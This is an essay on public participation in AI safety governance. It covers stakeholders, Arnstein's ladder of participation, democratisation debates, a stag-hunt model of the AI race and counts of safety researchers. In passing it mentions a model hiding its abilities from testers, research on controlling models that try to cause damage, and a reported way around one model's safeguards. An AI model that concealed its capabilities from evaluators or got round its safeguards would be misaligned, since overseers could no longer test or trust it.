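# Who is missing from AI safety, and how public engagement and policy input could be broadened

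## Who has a stake in AI safety, and what it means to take part

AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems. A fairly small group of researchers, company executives, government officials and research funders does that work or decides how much of it is enough. The consequences affect many more people, including workers, patients, job applicants and residents of countries that have no large AI developer. Governments, companies and campaigners have tried to involve more of these people through methods such as public comment periods and citizens' assemblies, in which residents chosen by lottery study an issue and make recommendations. Judging these efforts requires some idea of who has a stake in a decision and what counts as taking part in it.

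### One decision and the people around it

In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was preparing to release a model named Astra. OpenAI is a frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most capable general-purpose models. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It then concluded that they were good enough for a release, with the most advanced cybersecurity functions limited at first to a small group of testers.

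Only people inside the company have a formal role in reaching such a conclusion. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves it to the company whether to involve outsiders, providing that it "may" seek input from external experts and other stakeholders. Outside testers did try to break the safeguards on its models.

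Other people are affected by the result without helping to decide it. OpenAI warned that its extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws, which the software's maintainers then had to fix. Anyone whose bank or hospital runs vulnerable systems bears some of the remaining risk. OpenAI lists support tickets and reporting forms among the ways it learns of safety incidents, so users can contribute, but most can do so only after the release.

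Anthropic (2023) introduced the Responsible Scaling Policy as its own rulebook for catastrophic risks. Since April 2026, the policy has allowed the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can elect directors, to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Shortly before that change, Williams and Freund objected in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that the company set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact. The trust's new power addresses part of this objection, though the reviewers will presumably be specialists too.

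A government can take over a company's decision about an AI model without giving anyone else a say. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not easily tell who was foreign, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Amazon had told officials about a way around the model's safeguards and had raised its concerns with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios concluded that the United States could stop a model but had no clear answer on who should decide to do so, or on how the public would know that the decision was justified.

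### Narrow and broad safety

How we define AI safety affects who has a claim to be heard. In the narrow sense, it concerns severe harm from advanced systems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes the worry as future systems that malfunction catastrophically, or pursue the wrong objectives with superhuman ability, causing widespread, irreversible harm. Companies sometimes quantify severity. OpenAI, for example, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

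The broad sense of AI safety adds harms already occurring, such as discrimination or injury to users. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, defines safety as the absence of harm to people or the environment from a system's outcomes.

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants. Each rejection denies one person a job, so the tool would probably never reach a threshold of 50 deaths in one incident, however many employers used it. Under the broad definition, it is still a safety failure, and disabled job-seekers have the most to lose and are a good source of knowledge about how the tool goes wrong.

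Even under the narrow definition, where the feared harm is a catastrophe, everyone has a very large stake in AI safety, including people who have never used a chatbot. But only specialists in machine learning, weapons, computer security and a few related fields seem to know anything useful. A process that starts from the narrow definition will therefore tend to consult experts on everyone's behalf, while the broad one gives particular groups claims of their own. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* concludes that acceptable risk differs from sector to sector, and that developers need outside stakeholders' input to decide what their safety work should cover.

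### Who the stakeholders are

A stakeholder is a person or group that can affect decisions about AI safety or that feels their effects. Both parts of the definition are needed. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) examines what happens without the first part, in a criticism of value sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology. Its example is a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. A legislator will never use the system and is unlikely to be much affected by it, so a definition based only on effects excludes her, even though she may write the law that governs it. Including her because the system might assess her some day would make everyone in society a stakeholder. It would also make a corrupt legislator a more central stakeholder than an honest colleague, since the corrupt one is more likely to end up in court. The paper instead proposes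 grading stakeholders by their legitimacy, their power and the urgency of their claims.

Almost everybody has a stake in general-purpose AI, so some grading of stakeholders is hard to avoid. Lists of stakeholders can also easily leave people out. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a study of public perceptions, lists companies, regulators, the media, end users, auditors and the general public, among others. It has no separate entry for workers, and it includes affected communities only through the advocacy groups that represent them. An affected community is a group that bears the effects of an AI system whether or not it builds, buys or uses the system, so its members will often be missing from a list of customers. The table below lists affected communities separately from civil society, which means organisations outside government and business, such as charities,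 unions, advocacy groups and religious bodies.

| Group | Stake | Knowledge it holds | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | Whether their methods work and whether developers use them | How advanced systems fail, and how to test for it | Jobs at companies and institutes, papers, outside testing |
| Other AI researchers | Rules and release decisions that limit what they can study or build | Particular techniques and applications, including bias and reliability | Papers, conferences, standards committees |
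| Companies | Revenue, legal liability, position against competitors | Unpublished test results and records of use | Their own release decisions, direct contact with officials |
| Officials and legislators | Their duty to protect the public, and the blame if they fail | Law, enforcement, intelligence on threats | Legislation, orders, purchasing |
| Civil society | The interests of members or of a cause | Patterns across many cases, legal and campaigning skill | Written comments, hearings, lawsuits, campaigns |
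| Workers | Jobs, pay, surveillance, safety at work | How systems behave in daily use, and where staff work around them | Unions, bargaining, internal complaints |
| Affected communities | Wrongful decisions, discrimination, injury, lost services | First-hand experience of harm that developers may never see | Complaints, lawsuits, advocacy groups that speak for them |
| General public | Exposure to accidents and misuse, effects on prices, services and elections | Values, and the risks that people will accept for a given benefit | Voting, surveys, comment periods, product feedback |
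| People in countries without frontier AI companies | Harm that crosses borders, dependence on access that others control | Local languages, institutions and conditions of use | Their own governments, the United Nations, summits |

These groups overlap. A nurse whose hospital buys a diagnostic tool is a worker, a voter and sometimes a patient, and she may know different things in each role.

The last row is the easiest to forget from inside the United States or China. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that national rules cannot easily constrain a technology that crosses borders, and that no nation can escape its effects. The June order against Anthropic is an example, because it named foreign nationals as the people to cut off, and they cannot vote in American elections.

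*AI Literacy* (2026) lists ways for people without a professional role to take part. These range from giving feedback on a system, commenting on proposed rules and supporting organisations to more ambitious collective action, such as organising workers or putting communities in charge of their own data. The paper describes working examples as still marginal compared with the scale at which companies and governments are deploying AI.

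### Arnstein's ladder

These routes give participants different amounts of power. The best-known way of ranking them comes from Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she defined participation as power for people who had none, and ranked its forms on eight rungs by how much control citizens have over the result.

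The bottom rungs of Arnstein's ladder are manipulation, where officials put residents on a committee to win their support, and therapy, where officials treat a grievance as a defect in the person who complains. The next rungs are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein called all three tokenism because people may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Residents gain decision-making power only on the top rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

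Four levels are enough for most decisions about AI:

- People are **informed** when decision-makers tell them what they intend to do and why.
- They are **consulted** when an authority or company asks for their views and keeps the whole decision for itself.
- They are **involved** when they help to work out the options over time, for instance on an advisory panel, while someone else still decides.
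- They **share the decision** when they hold votes, a veto or authority over some part of it.

Manipulation and therapy fall below all four levels. Deliberation is a structured discussion in which participants receive information, hear opposing views and then give a judgement. Its level depends on what the authority has promised to do with that judgement.

Even the lowest level of participation is not guaranteed. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not released the text by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it. At higher levels, *The urban right to AI* (2026) finds that many supposedly participatory AI projects stop at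 user surveys, one-off consultations or transparency reports, and give nobody an enforceable right to influence the outcome.

Consultation can also go wrong because the authority controls the question. In the 1960s, repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein objected that most of them had answered without knowing their options, and might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic, and cited the vote as proof that residents had participated in planning.

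The ladder is a simplification, as Arnstein admitted. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc. The ladder also leaves out obstacles to reaching the higher rungs, such as officials' prejudice and citizens' lack of money, knowledge or organisation. It was designed for neighbourhoods, whose residents at least know that the city is planning something. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) adapts it by asking whether people are informed, whether they consent and whether they have real agency. Asking about consent is useful when a system acts on people who never chose to deal with it. A higher level of participation is not always better, and the arguments for and against wider participation depend partly on which decisions suit which level.

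### When a group is under-engaged

A group is under-engaged when either its stake or its relevant knowledge would justify much more access or influence than it has. Patients may qualify because of what they stand to lose, and the staff who review a chatbot's worst conversations may qualify because of what they know.

Giving each group in the table the same number of seats would be a poor standard, because the general public, which is nearly everyone, would get no more seats than a small profession. Allocating seats by population would leave almost no room for a small community that bears a concentrated harm, or for the few people who can test a model for dangerous abilities. The person in a seat also may not speak for their group. A government review that Arnstein cites found that the residents who took part in Model Cities planning came disproportionately from the upwardly mobile working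 class, so their agreement was weak evidence of what the unemployed or the young wanted. One way to address this problem is sortition, which is selection by lottery, adjusted to match the population on traits such as age and education.

The test requires judgement because stake and knowledge have no common unit. It works best when the gap is wide, and a claim that a group is under-engaged should name the group's stake or knowledge and the decision it cannot influence. The test also does not prescribe a remedy. For example, a hospital patient has a large stake in Astra's release, but that does not mean she should see the details of an unrepaired security flaw.

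Influence is harder to observe than presence, so it helps to distinguish access, voice and uptake. Access is a chance to take part, such as an invitation, an open comment period or a meeting with an official. A group has voice when it puts its view to the people who decide. Uptake is a traceable effect of that view on the decision. An attendance list is evidence of access but shows little about voice or uptake.

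In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents, most of whom attended three to five meetings a week, spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds. Several Black representatives pointed out that the plan put four in the white half of the neighbourhood and two in the Black half. A city official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs that most of the residents did not understand, and they endorsed the plan. In Arnstein's account, the residents had access and voice but no uptake, though the minutes would have recorded their consent.

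In Denver, by contrast, consultation changed a programme even though it ranks low on the ladder of participation. Planners assumed that residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the city agreed to create credit institutions instead. The level at which people take part and the effect they have therefore need separate evidence.

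Uptake of public input is easiest to establish when someone can compare a draft with the final text. Philadelphia residents rewrote the participation section of their city's funding application, replacing a weak advisory role with shared power, and the city submitted their version word for word. Decisions about AI rarely leave such a clear record. A company may consult the public and then make a change it had already planned, or an official may follow advice without mentioning it. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 went through no public process, and the government acted within three days of the model's release.

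## The case for wider participation and the case against

People who want a wider public to shape AI often call for "democratising" it. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger, Ovadya and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the word: letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, spreading its profits, and spreading influence over its governance. These goals can conflict. An AI tool for discovering drugs would directly help a fairly small group of researchers, but someone could also use it to find new toxins. If the public wanted the tool restricted, following its wishes would democratise governance but limit who could use the tool. Seger and colleagues give priority to governance because they think wider access is desirable only if the people it affects would want it. Wider participation in AI safety is a way of democratising governance, and its supporters base their case on people's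 rights, their knowledge, and the legitimacy of decisions.

### A say for the people affected

The argument from rights has three premises: people should have a say in decisions that significantly shape their lives, decisions about AI shape the lives of many people who cannot easily avoid the systems, and existing institutions give those people little say. If all three are true, those people have a claim to more say.

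The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich denies that AI creates such a claim. His paper *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) reconstructs his reasoning. Participation takes considerable resources, so it needs a justification. That could be coercive power, a pervasive impact on people's lives, or their involvement in a shared cooperative system. Himmelreich thinks that AI adds none of these. A court that uses software to predict reoffending already had coercive power without the software, and it is already legally accountable. In his view, new forms of participation would largely duplicate the existing ones.

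Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people, because medicine, finance and the courts now depend on it and nobody can opt out of all three. This seems too broad. Nobody can opt out of electricity or accounting software either, and few people want citizens' panels on those. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) give a better reply in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*. They argue that search engines and social media feeds could not exist without their algorithms, so their impact cannot be attributed to an older institution. They also note that civil servants in Dutch municipalities developed algorithmic systems without a policy choice by elected politicians, so the existing democratic controls did not cover those decisions.

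The principle also requires us to know who is affected, but with a global technology, who is affected depends on what the decision-makers choose. If OpenAI had withheld Astra, it would mainly have hurt people who wanted to use it, including those who wanted to repair their own software. Releasing it put some of the risk on people who may never use it. We could avoid this circularity by counting everyone whom any of the options might affect, but for a general-purpose model that is most of the world.

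Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that a system with global reach, such as ChatGPT, demands far more participation than a medical tool, and they want representative groups to take part instead of everybody. That is workable, but it weakens each person's right to participate, since the chance of a seat in a global assembly of 1,000 people would be about one in eight million. The argument for such a right is much stronger when the burden falls heavily on a small group, such as benefit claimants whom a fraud-detection system might wrongly accuse.

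### What outsiders know

Even a company that cared nothing for anyone's rights might want outsiders' help, because they can share knowledge relevant to safety, some of which the company's own tests will miss. Hospitals, for example, have adopted speech-to-text tools to write up consultations. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* cites research that found invented material in the resulting records, including racial commentary and imagined treatments. A developer reading such a fluent note probably cannot tell that a treatment never happened, but the patient can see it at once.

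Local knowledge helps with a technical question when the answer depends on how people use the system. The blog post *Public engagement with AI* lists "distributional shift" among the terms that baffle outsiders. It means that a system is receiving data unlike its training data. Hospital staff may never have heard the term, but they will know that the clinic has started treating a different group of patients. They have no such advantage in judging whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers. The case for participation based on local knowledge is therefore strongest for systems already in use, and weaker for the severe risks from advanced models that concern AI safety in the narrow sense.

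The argument that participation produces better results supports less participation than its advocates tend to want. A good reporting form might collect the same information without giving anyone a vote. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that if participation is valuable only for its results, any arrangement with better results can replace it. They argue that developers should listen to the people affected even when this does not improve the system, because listening is part of treating them as equals.

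### Decisions that last

Seger and colleagues use "legitimacy" to mean acceptance that a decision-making process was fair and well considered. People can accept the process even if they dislike the decision. Rules for AI need years of cooperation from people who would have preferred different rules. Supporters of wider participation argue that these people are more likely to accept the process if someone has listened to them, and more likely to cooperate if they accept it.

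Some evidence supports the last step. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants did not find the algorithm fairer when they were told how it worked, but they did when they could discuss the division and change it, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. They may have valued the chance to speak, or the discussion may have persuaded them that no better division was available. In a study by Martin and Waldman, people considered an algorithm's decision illegitimate if it rested on arbitrary or immoral grounds, even when the outcome was good. When the grounds were acceptable, good outcomes made the decision seem more legitimate.

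These experiments measured people's judgements of a decision, so they don't show that a safety rule would survive a change of government. The 80% figure should also worry supporters of participation, because if discussion makes people happier with an unchanged result, an organisation that doesn't intend to change anything has a reason to hold discussions.

### The costs of taking part

Himmelreich also objects that the burdens of participation fall unfairly. Marginalised people have the least time, money and freedom to organise, so a process meant to correct injustice can give most of the influence to people who were already comfortable. He argues too that participation creates moral oversights of its own. He proposes instead making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* likewise favours indirect democratic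 oversight, because direct participation could be slow, expensive and demanding for citizens.

Paying participants would remove part of the problem, and Wielinga and Buijsman recommend it. They concede that some people, such as benefit claimants who are unable to work, may be unable to take part on any terms, so officials must find other ways to learn what they need. Himmelreich is right that involving everyone in everything would be a mistake, and Maas and Moreno Inglés agree. But his remedy, making public administration more democratic, fits a welfare office better than a frontier AI company. It would not have applied to Astra's release, which OpenAI decided on internally.

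In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions but allow that democratisation may have real drawbacks. Several of the practical objections seem to be reasons to design participation differently rather than to reduce it.

### Expertise, speed and secrecy

Much of what matters in AI safety is mathematical. *Public engagement with AI* is written by someone who follows AI researchers online but doesn't understand most of what they discuss, and who doubts that better communication or more diverse voices would easily solve the problem. On this view, a lay panel will either talk in generalities or repeat what its advisers have told it.

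The usual reply is to divide the work between citizens and specialists. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that citizens say in advance what they value and how much risk they will accept, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted properly. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents. This division is largely sensible, since mathematics cannot determine how large a risk of a cyberattack is worth accepting for better software. But the two kinds of judgement are hard to separate. A company that calls its safeguards good enough is both estimating a risk and accepting it. And if experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, citizens who set the acceptable level still have to decide which experts to believe.

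Speed is a separate difficulty. *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health* warned in 2020 that the forces driving AI could not be slowed to the pace of public deliberation. No assembly could have met in the 90 minutes that Anthropic had to cut off foreign users from Fable 5. The forum post suggests that citizens help set limits on emergency action in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them. These limits would need regular revision because they may not suit the next generation of models.

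The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a faster format in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026). AI companies would first consult people around the world through their chatbots and draft a set of principles within months. Participants would then correct the draft in live online discussions. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly that could ratify or replace the draft.

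Secrecy hinders public participation less before a decision than after it. Citizens don't need the details of a particular security flaw to say which dangers justify withholding a model. But they may need records that officials want to protect in order to judge afterward whether those officials acted properly. A small group with security clearance could read the records, but everyone else would have to trust what the group reported.

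### Organised interests and party politics

Well-funded groups can fill a process that is open to the public. David Altman's *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) describes political players and advocacy groups using AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. Seger and colleagues note that participants in open processes select themselves, which weakens any claim to speak for the public. They therefore favour choosing participants by lottery, which makes the group harder for a lobby to pack.

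A trade association can try to influence a citizens' assembly's choice of question, experts and briefing material, and it remains active after the assembly disbands. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the research focus on temporary assemblies and argues for more attention to enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour.

In Landemore's fast consultation, the companies under discussion would own the software that asks the questions and summarises the answers. Landemore acknowledges this weakness and cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person holds, and tended to understate how much moral views vary around the world. She suggests having several models debate one another, though a few companies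 would still control them all. Organised interests would still have influence if the public were excluded, as Amazon's private warning about Fable 5 showed.

Political polarisation makes it harder to agree on a fair process. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans in the polls that reported results by party. President Trump has rejected a slowdown and blamed "negative forces" for raising the idea. A public discussion of the subject might therefore turn into a partisan contest.

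People can accept a process as fair even if they dislike the outcome, so disagreement alone would not defeat the purpose. The more serious danger is that they reject the process itself. Organisers can balance an assembly by party, as they do by age, but they cannot stop party leaders from calling it rigged.

### Participation as cover

The objection that supporters of participation press hardest is that companies and governments will use it to legitimize decisions they have already made. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues call this "participation-washing". They argue that much participation in AI already takes the form of unpaid work. Hundreds of thousands of people took the photographs in ImageNet, a dataset foundational to modern image recognition. Web users label pictures when they prove to a website that they are human. Often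 nobody asks for their consent or pays them.

Consultation at least involves asking people what they think, but it can be done just for show. Sloane and colleagues cite cities that require developers to hold workshops before granting a building permit, whether or not anyone acts on what residents say. They contrast this with "participation as justice", meaning long-term partnerships that benefit both sides. Companies have trouble sustaining these because they want to expand a product to new places without costs rising in proportion, and a partnership needs continual work in each place. The first participants' contributions also become less relevant as the product moves into settings they never knew.

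Earlier experience with office technology supports this worry. In the 1970s and 1980s, large American companies involved users in design to improve products and cut costs. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), consumers got somewhat better products, but participants did not necessarily benefit and were very unlikely to gain power.

Sloane and colleagues propose changing how companies use participation rather than ending it. They want companies to seek consent and pay for the work people already do, design each consultation for its setting, and speak of justice only where they make a lasting commitment. They also propose a public database of failed participation projects. Maas and Moreno Inglés add a simple test of whether participants can refuse the system altogether. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a scale of "Democracy Levels" for judging an organisation's progress towards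 democratic decisions. Any such test has to consider which decisions the organisation opened up, since a company could give participants full control of a chatbot's tone and still make every release decision itself.

### Slowing AI as a stag hunt

The most ambitious recent proposal gives the public a part in slowing the AI race. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a September 2026 essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, explained how a citizens' assembly might change the behaviour of rivals. It appeared eleven days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed with him within hours, but the race continued. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already argued for citizens chosen by lottery, and *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly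 Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) for a global assembly.

Landemore and Tang see two races, one inside the other. Companies compete with each other, and the United States competes with China. American companies and officials cite the race with China to argue against binding rules for the race between companies. The essay compares both races to a stag hunt, a parable from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Each hunter prefers the stag and will wait for it if he trusts the others to wait. In the AI version, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

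The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A does best by slowing down too, because that is worth 4 to A and racing is worth 3. If B races, A does best by racing. Suppose A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*. On average, slowing down is then worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so A does better by slowing down when *p* is above two-thirds. Raising A's estimate of *p* from 50% to 80% would therefore lead it to slow down without any threat.

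An assembly without enforcement power could therefore succeed in this game if it raised trust enough. Landemore and Tang say that raising trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would help with verification. But a rival has little reason to rely on evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds. The proposed witness is a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments.

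Such an assembly could set thresholds that no competitor had written, and its members would have no shares to protect. It would depend on the evaluators to discover a secret training run, and companies and governments can withdraw the evaluators' access. The US government might also doubt that members living in China could speak freely, and the Chinese government might suspect the organisers. The necessary trust becomes harder to reach with more players. If A has five rivals, and each is independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all five do so is 59%, below the two-thirds that A needs.

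All of this assumes that the race is a stag hunt. According to Hendrix, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". A leader who believes this may value racing alone at 5, above the 4 from a shared slowdown. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Even if A were certain that B would slow down, A would still race, only with more confidence of winning.

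To bring back the stag hunt, someone would have to penalize racing alone. Taking 2 points from a lone racer would restore the numbers in the table. In her own essay a month earlier, Landemore suggested such penalties for countries and companies that refuse a global AI constitution, including exclusion from joint safety research and from preferential deals on chips. She compares the constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce and whose influence grew over decades. An assembly could recommend the exclusions much sooner, but governments and chip suppliers would have to impose them, and the two governments most able to do so are the ones racing.

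## Who does AI safety research

How much outsiders could add to AI safety depends partly on who already works in it. Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so people who have tried to count them have used sources such as staff lists, conference papers and applications for training instead. These counts use different definitions of safety, and their results differ quite a lot on the field's size and make-up.

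### Counting people

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers. He had estimated a total of 400 for 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, governance, advocacy and similar tasks. He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety. Most of the 67 active technical groups were small. The largest were the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 people, and Anthropic, with 40.

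A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, which would leave out a professor who works on safety full time but doesn't use the label. McAleese had put the commenter's own group at 10 people, when 18 would have been closer. The commenter also noted that many Chinese groups were missing. The Chinese groups on the list have about 45 people, or 4% of the total.

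McAleese also overcounted in some places. He listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but one of its staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. He accepted both criticisms. His total, about the number of people who work at a mid-sized hospital, is probably too low for the whole field but is a fair guide to the size of its organised core.

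### Counting papers

Many of the people missing from a staff list have published conference papers. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their main work at three large annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A classification released in 2026 used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted there since 2019. The model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety. The number rose from nine in 2019 (0.3% of that year's papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), with NeurIPS still to come.

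A second search checked the full texts for ties to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a tie, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved. Researchers with these ties publish far more than they used to, but most of the growth has come from researchers without them. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change that result.

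The classification is good evidence that safety research now has a wider range of employers and funders, but weak evidence that it has a wider range of disciplines. The newcomers have no visible link to safety organisations, but most presumably have the usual technical training, since they got a paper into a leading machine-learning conference. The model sorted papers by topic, so some newcomers may not think of themselves as safety researchers. The largest topic, with 657 papers, was interpretability, which means working out what happens inside an AI model. People also study that out of curiosity, or to build a better product.

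Only 26 of the 2,328 papers were about policy and governance. This mostly reflects what these conferences accept, since McAleese found almost as many people in non-technical work as in technical work. Policy researchers tend to write reports, briefings and law articles instead. The conference proceedings also leave out some of the technical work on severe risks. They contained nine papers on control (preventing a model from doing damage even if it tries to) and three on biological risks. Much of the research on these subjects appears in preprints, company reports and blog posts.

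*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) is a second count that uses a wider set of conferences. It covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the main ones on language processing and AI ethics. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, and in 2025 safety papers outnumbered ethics papers by 1,282 to 1,213. The two counts aren't fully independent, because they share three conferences and both used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But Silva also ran samples through another company's model, and one author judged the cases where the models disagreed.

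In Silva's count, about 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements of a model, while 0.8% drew on systems already in use. Only 1.1% studied people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in the abstracts of 11% of safety papers and 78% of ethics papers. If patients and hospital staff notice failures that developers cannot see, safety researchers have few ways to learn from them because they so rarely study people.

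Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's analysis, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. These counts are low partly because, under the definitions used, most work on social bias in language models counted as ethics. Silva therefore checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, regardless of category, and found that only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Some of the others found that filters for toxic language, which are themselves a safety measure, harmed speakers of African American English.

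Silva attributes the silence about race to the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement, which the paper connects to eugenics. Counts of papers cannot test that explanation. A simpler one is that researchers who study racial harm already had conferences that welcomed their work. Three ethics conferences published 55% of the race-focused papers, but only 2.5% of all the papers counted.

### Safety and ethics as separate circles

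Safety and ethics researchers often attend the same events. In Silva's count, two-thirds of ethics papers appeared at the general machine-learning and language conferences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines whether the two groups also work together.

The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper's score was the share of its matched terms that were safety terms, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. Scores ran from 0 for pure ethics to 1 for pure safety, and only 609 papers fell in between. The study scored authors in the same way, based on their papers.

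Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written a paper together. Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join people on the same side of the divide, which came to 83.1%. It would be about 50% if the two sides were equally large and people chose co-authors at random.

Roytburg and Miller also checked how often chains of co-authors connect safety researchers to ethics researchers. Chains of at most five steps connected 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each group, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

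The homophily figure probably overstates the divide. An author's score is based on their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so writing together makes their scores more similar. Random shuffling breaks that connection, so it cannot correct for this effect. Also, 51% of authors in the network had a mixed score, which is hard to reconcile with two isolated groups.

The paper's warning that cooperation depends on a few go-betweens is weaker still. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two sides, but they still lay on 53% when the labels showing each author's side were shuffled. Most of that concentration therefore comes from the structure of the whole network. The finding of a gap is still believable because it fits Silva's evidence that the two groups use different methods to study different harms.

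Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks with mixed panels of reviewers, and tests that score a model on both fairness and resistance to misuse. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI exists partly to bring safety and ethics researchers together, but Roytburg and Miller note that even its calls for papers have tended to put the two subjects in separate tracks.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) partly blame how people describe the field. Recent debate has tied AI safety closely to existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They argue that this puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what safety work involves, and makes people who doubt this risk resist safety measures in general.

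"AI Safety for Everyone" reviews 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to show that the field covers more than existential risk. It sorts the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its input is slightly corrupted. The smallest deals with undesirable behaviour, which includes existential risk. The review concludes that AI safety belongs to the same tradition as safety engineering in aviation or nuclear power.

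The review's method helped to produce this result. The search terms were words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and robustness to noise is a standard engineering topic. The search closed in November 2023, before most of the recent growth, and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk happens. A review of papers also cannot show that talk of extinction drove anyone away. That would take evidence from people who left the field or decided against joining it. The review does establish that many researchers whom the narrow definition excludes already work on problems that an engineer would recognise as safety.

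### Countries and funders

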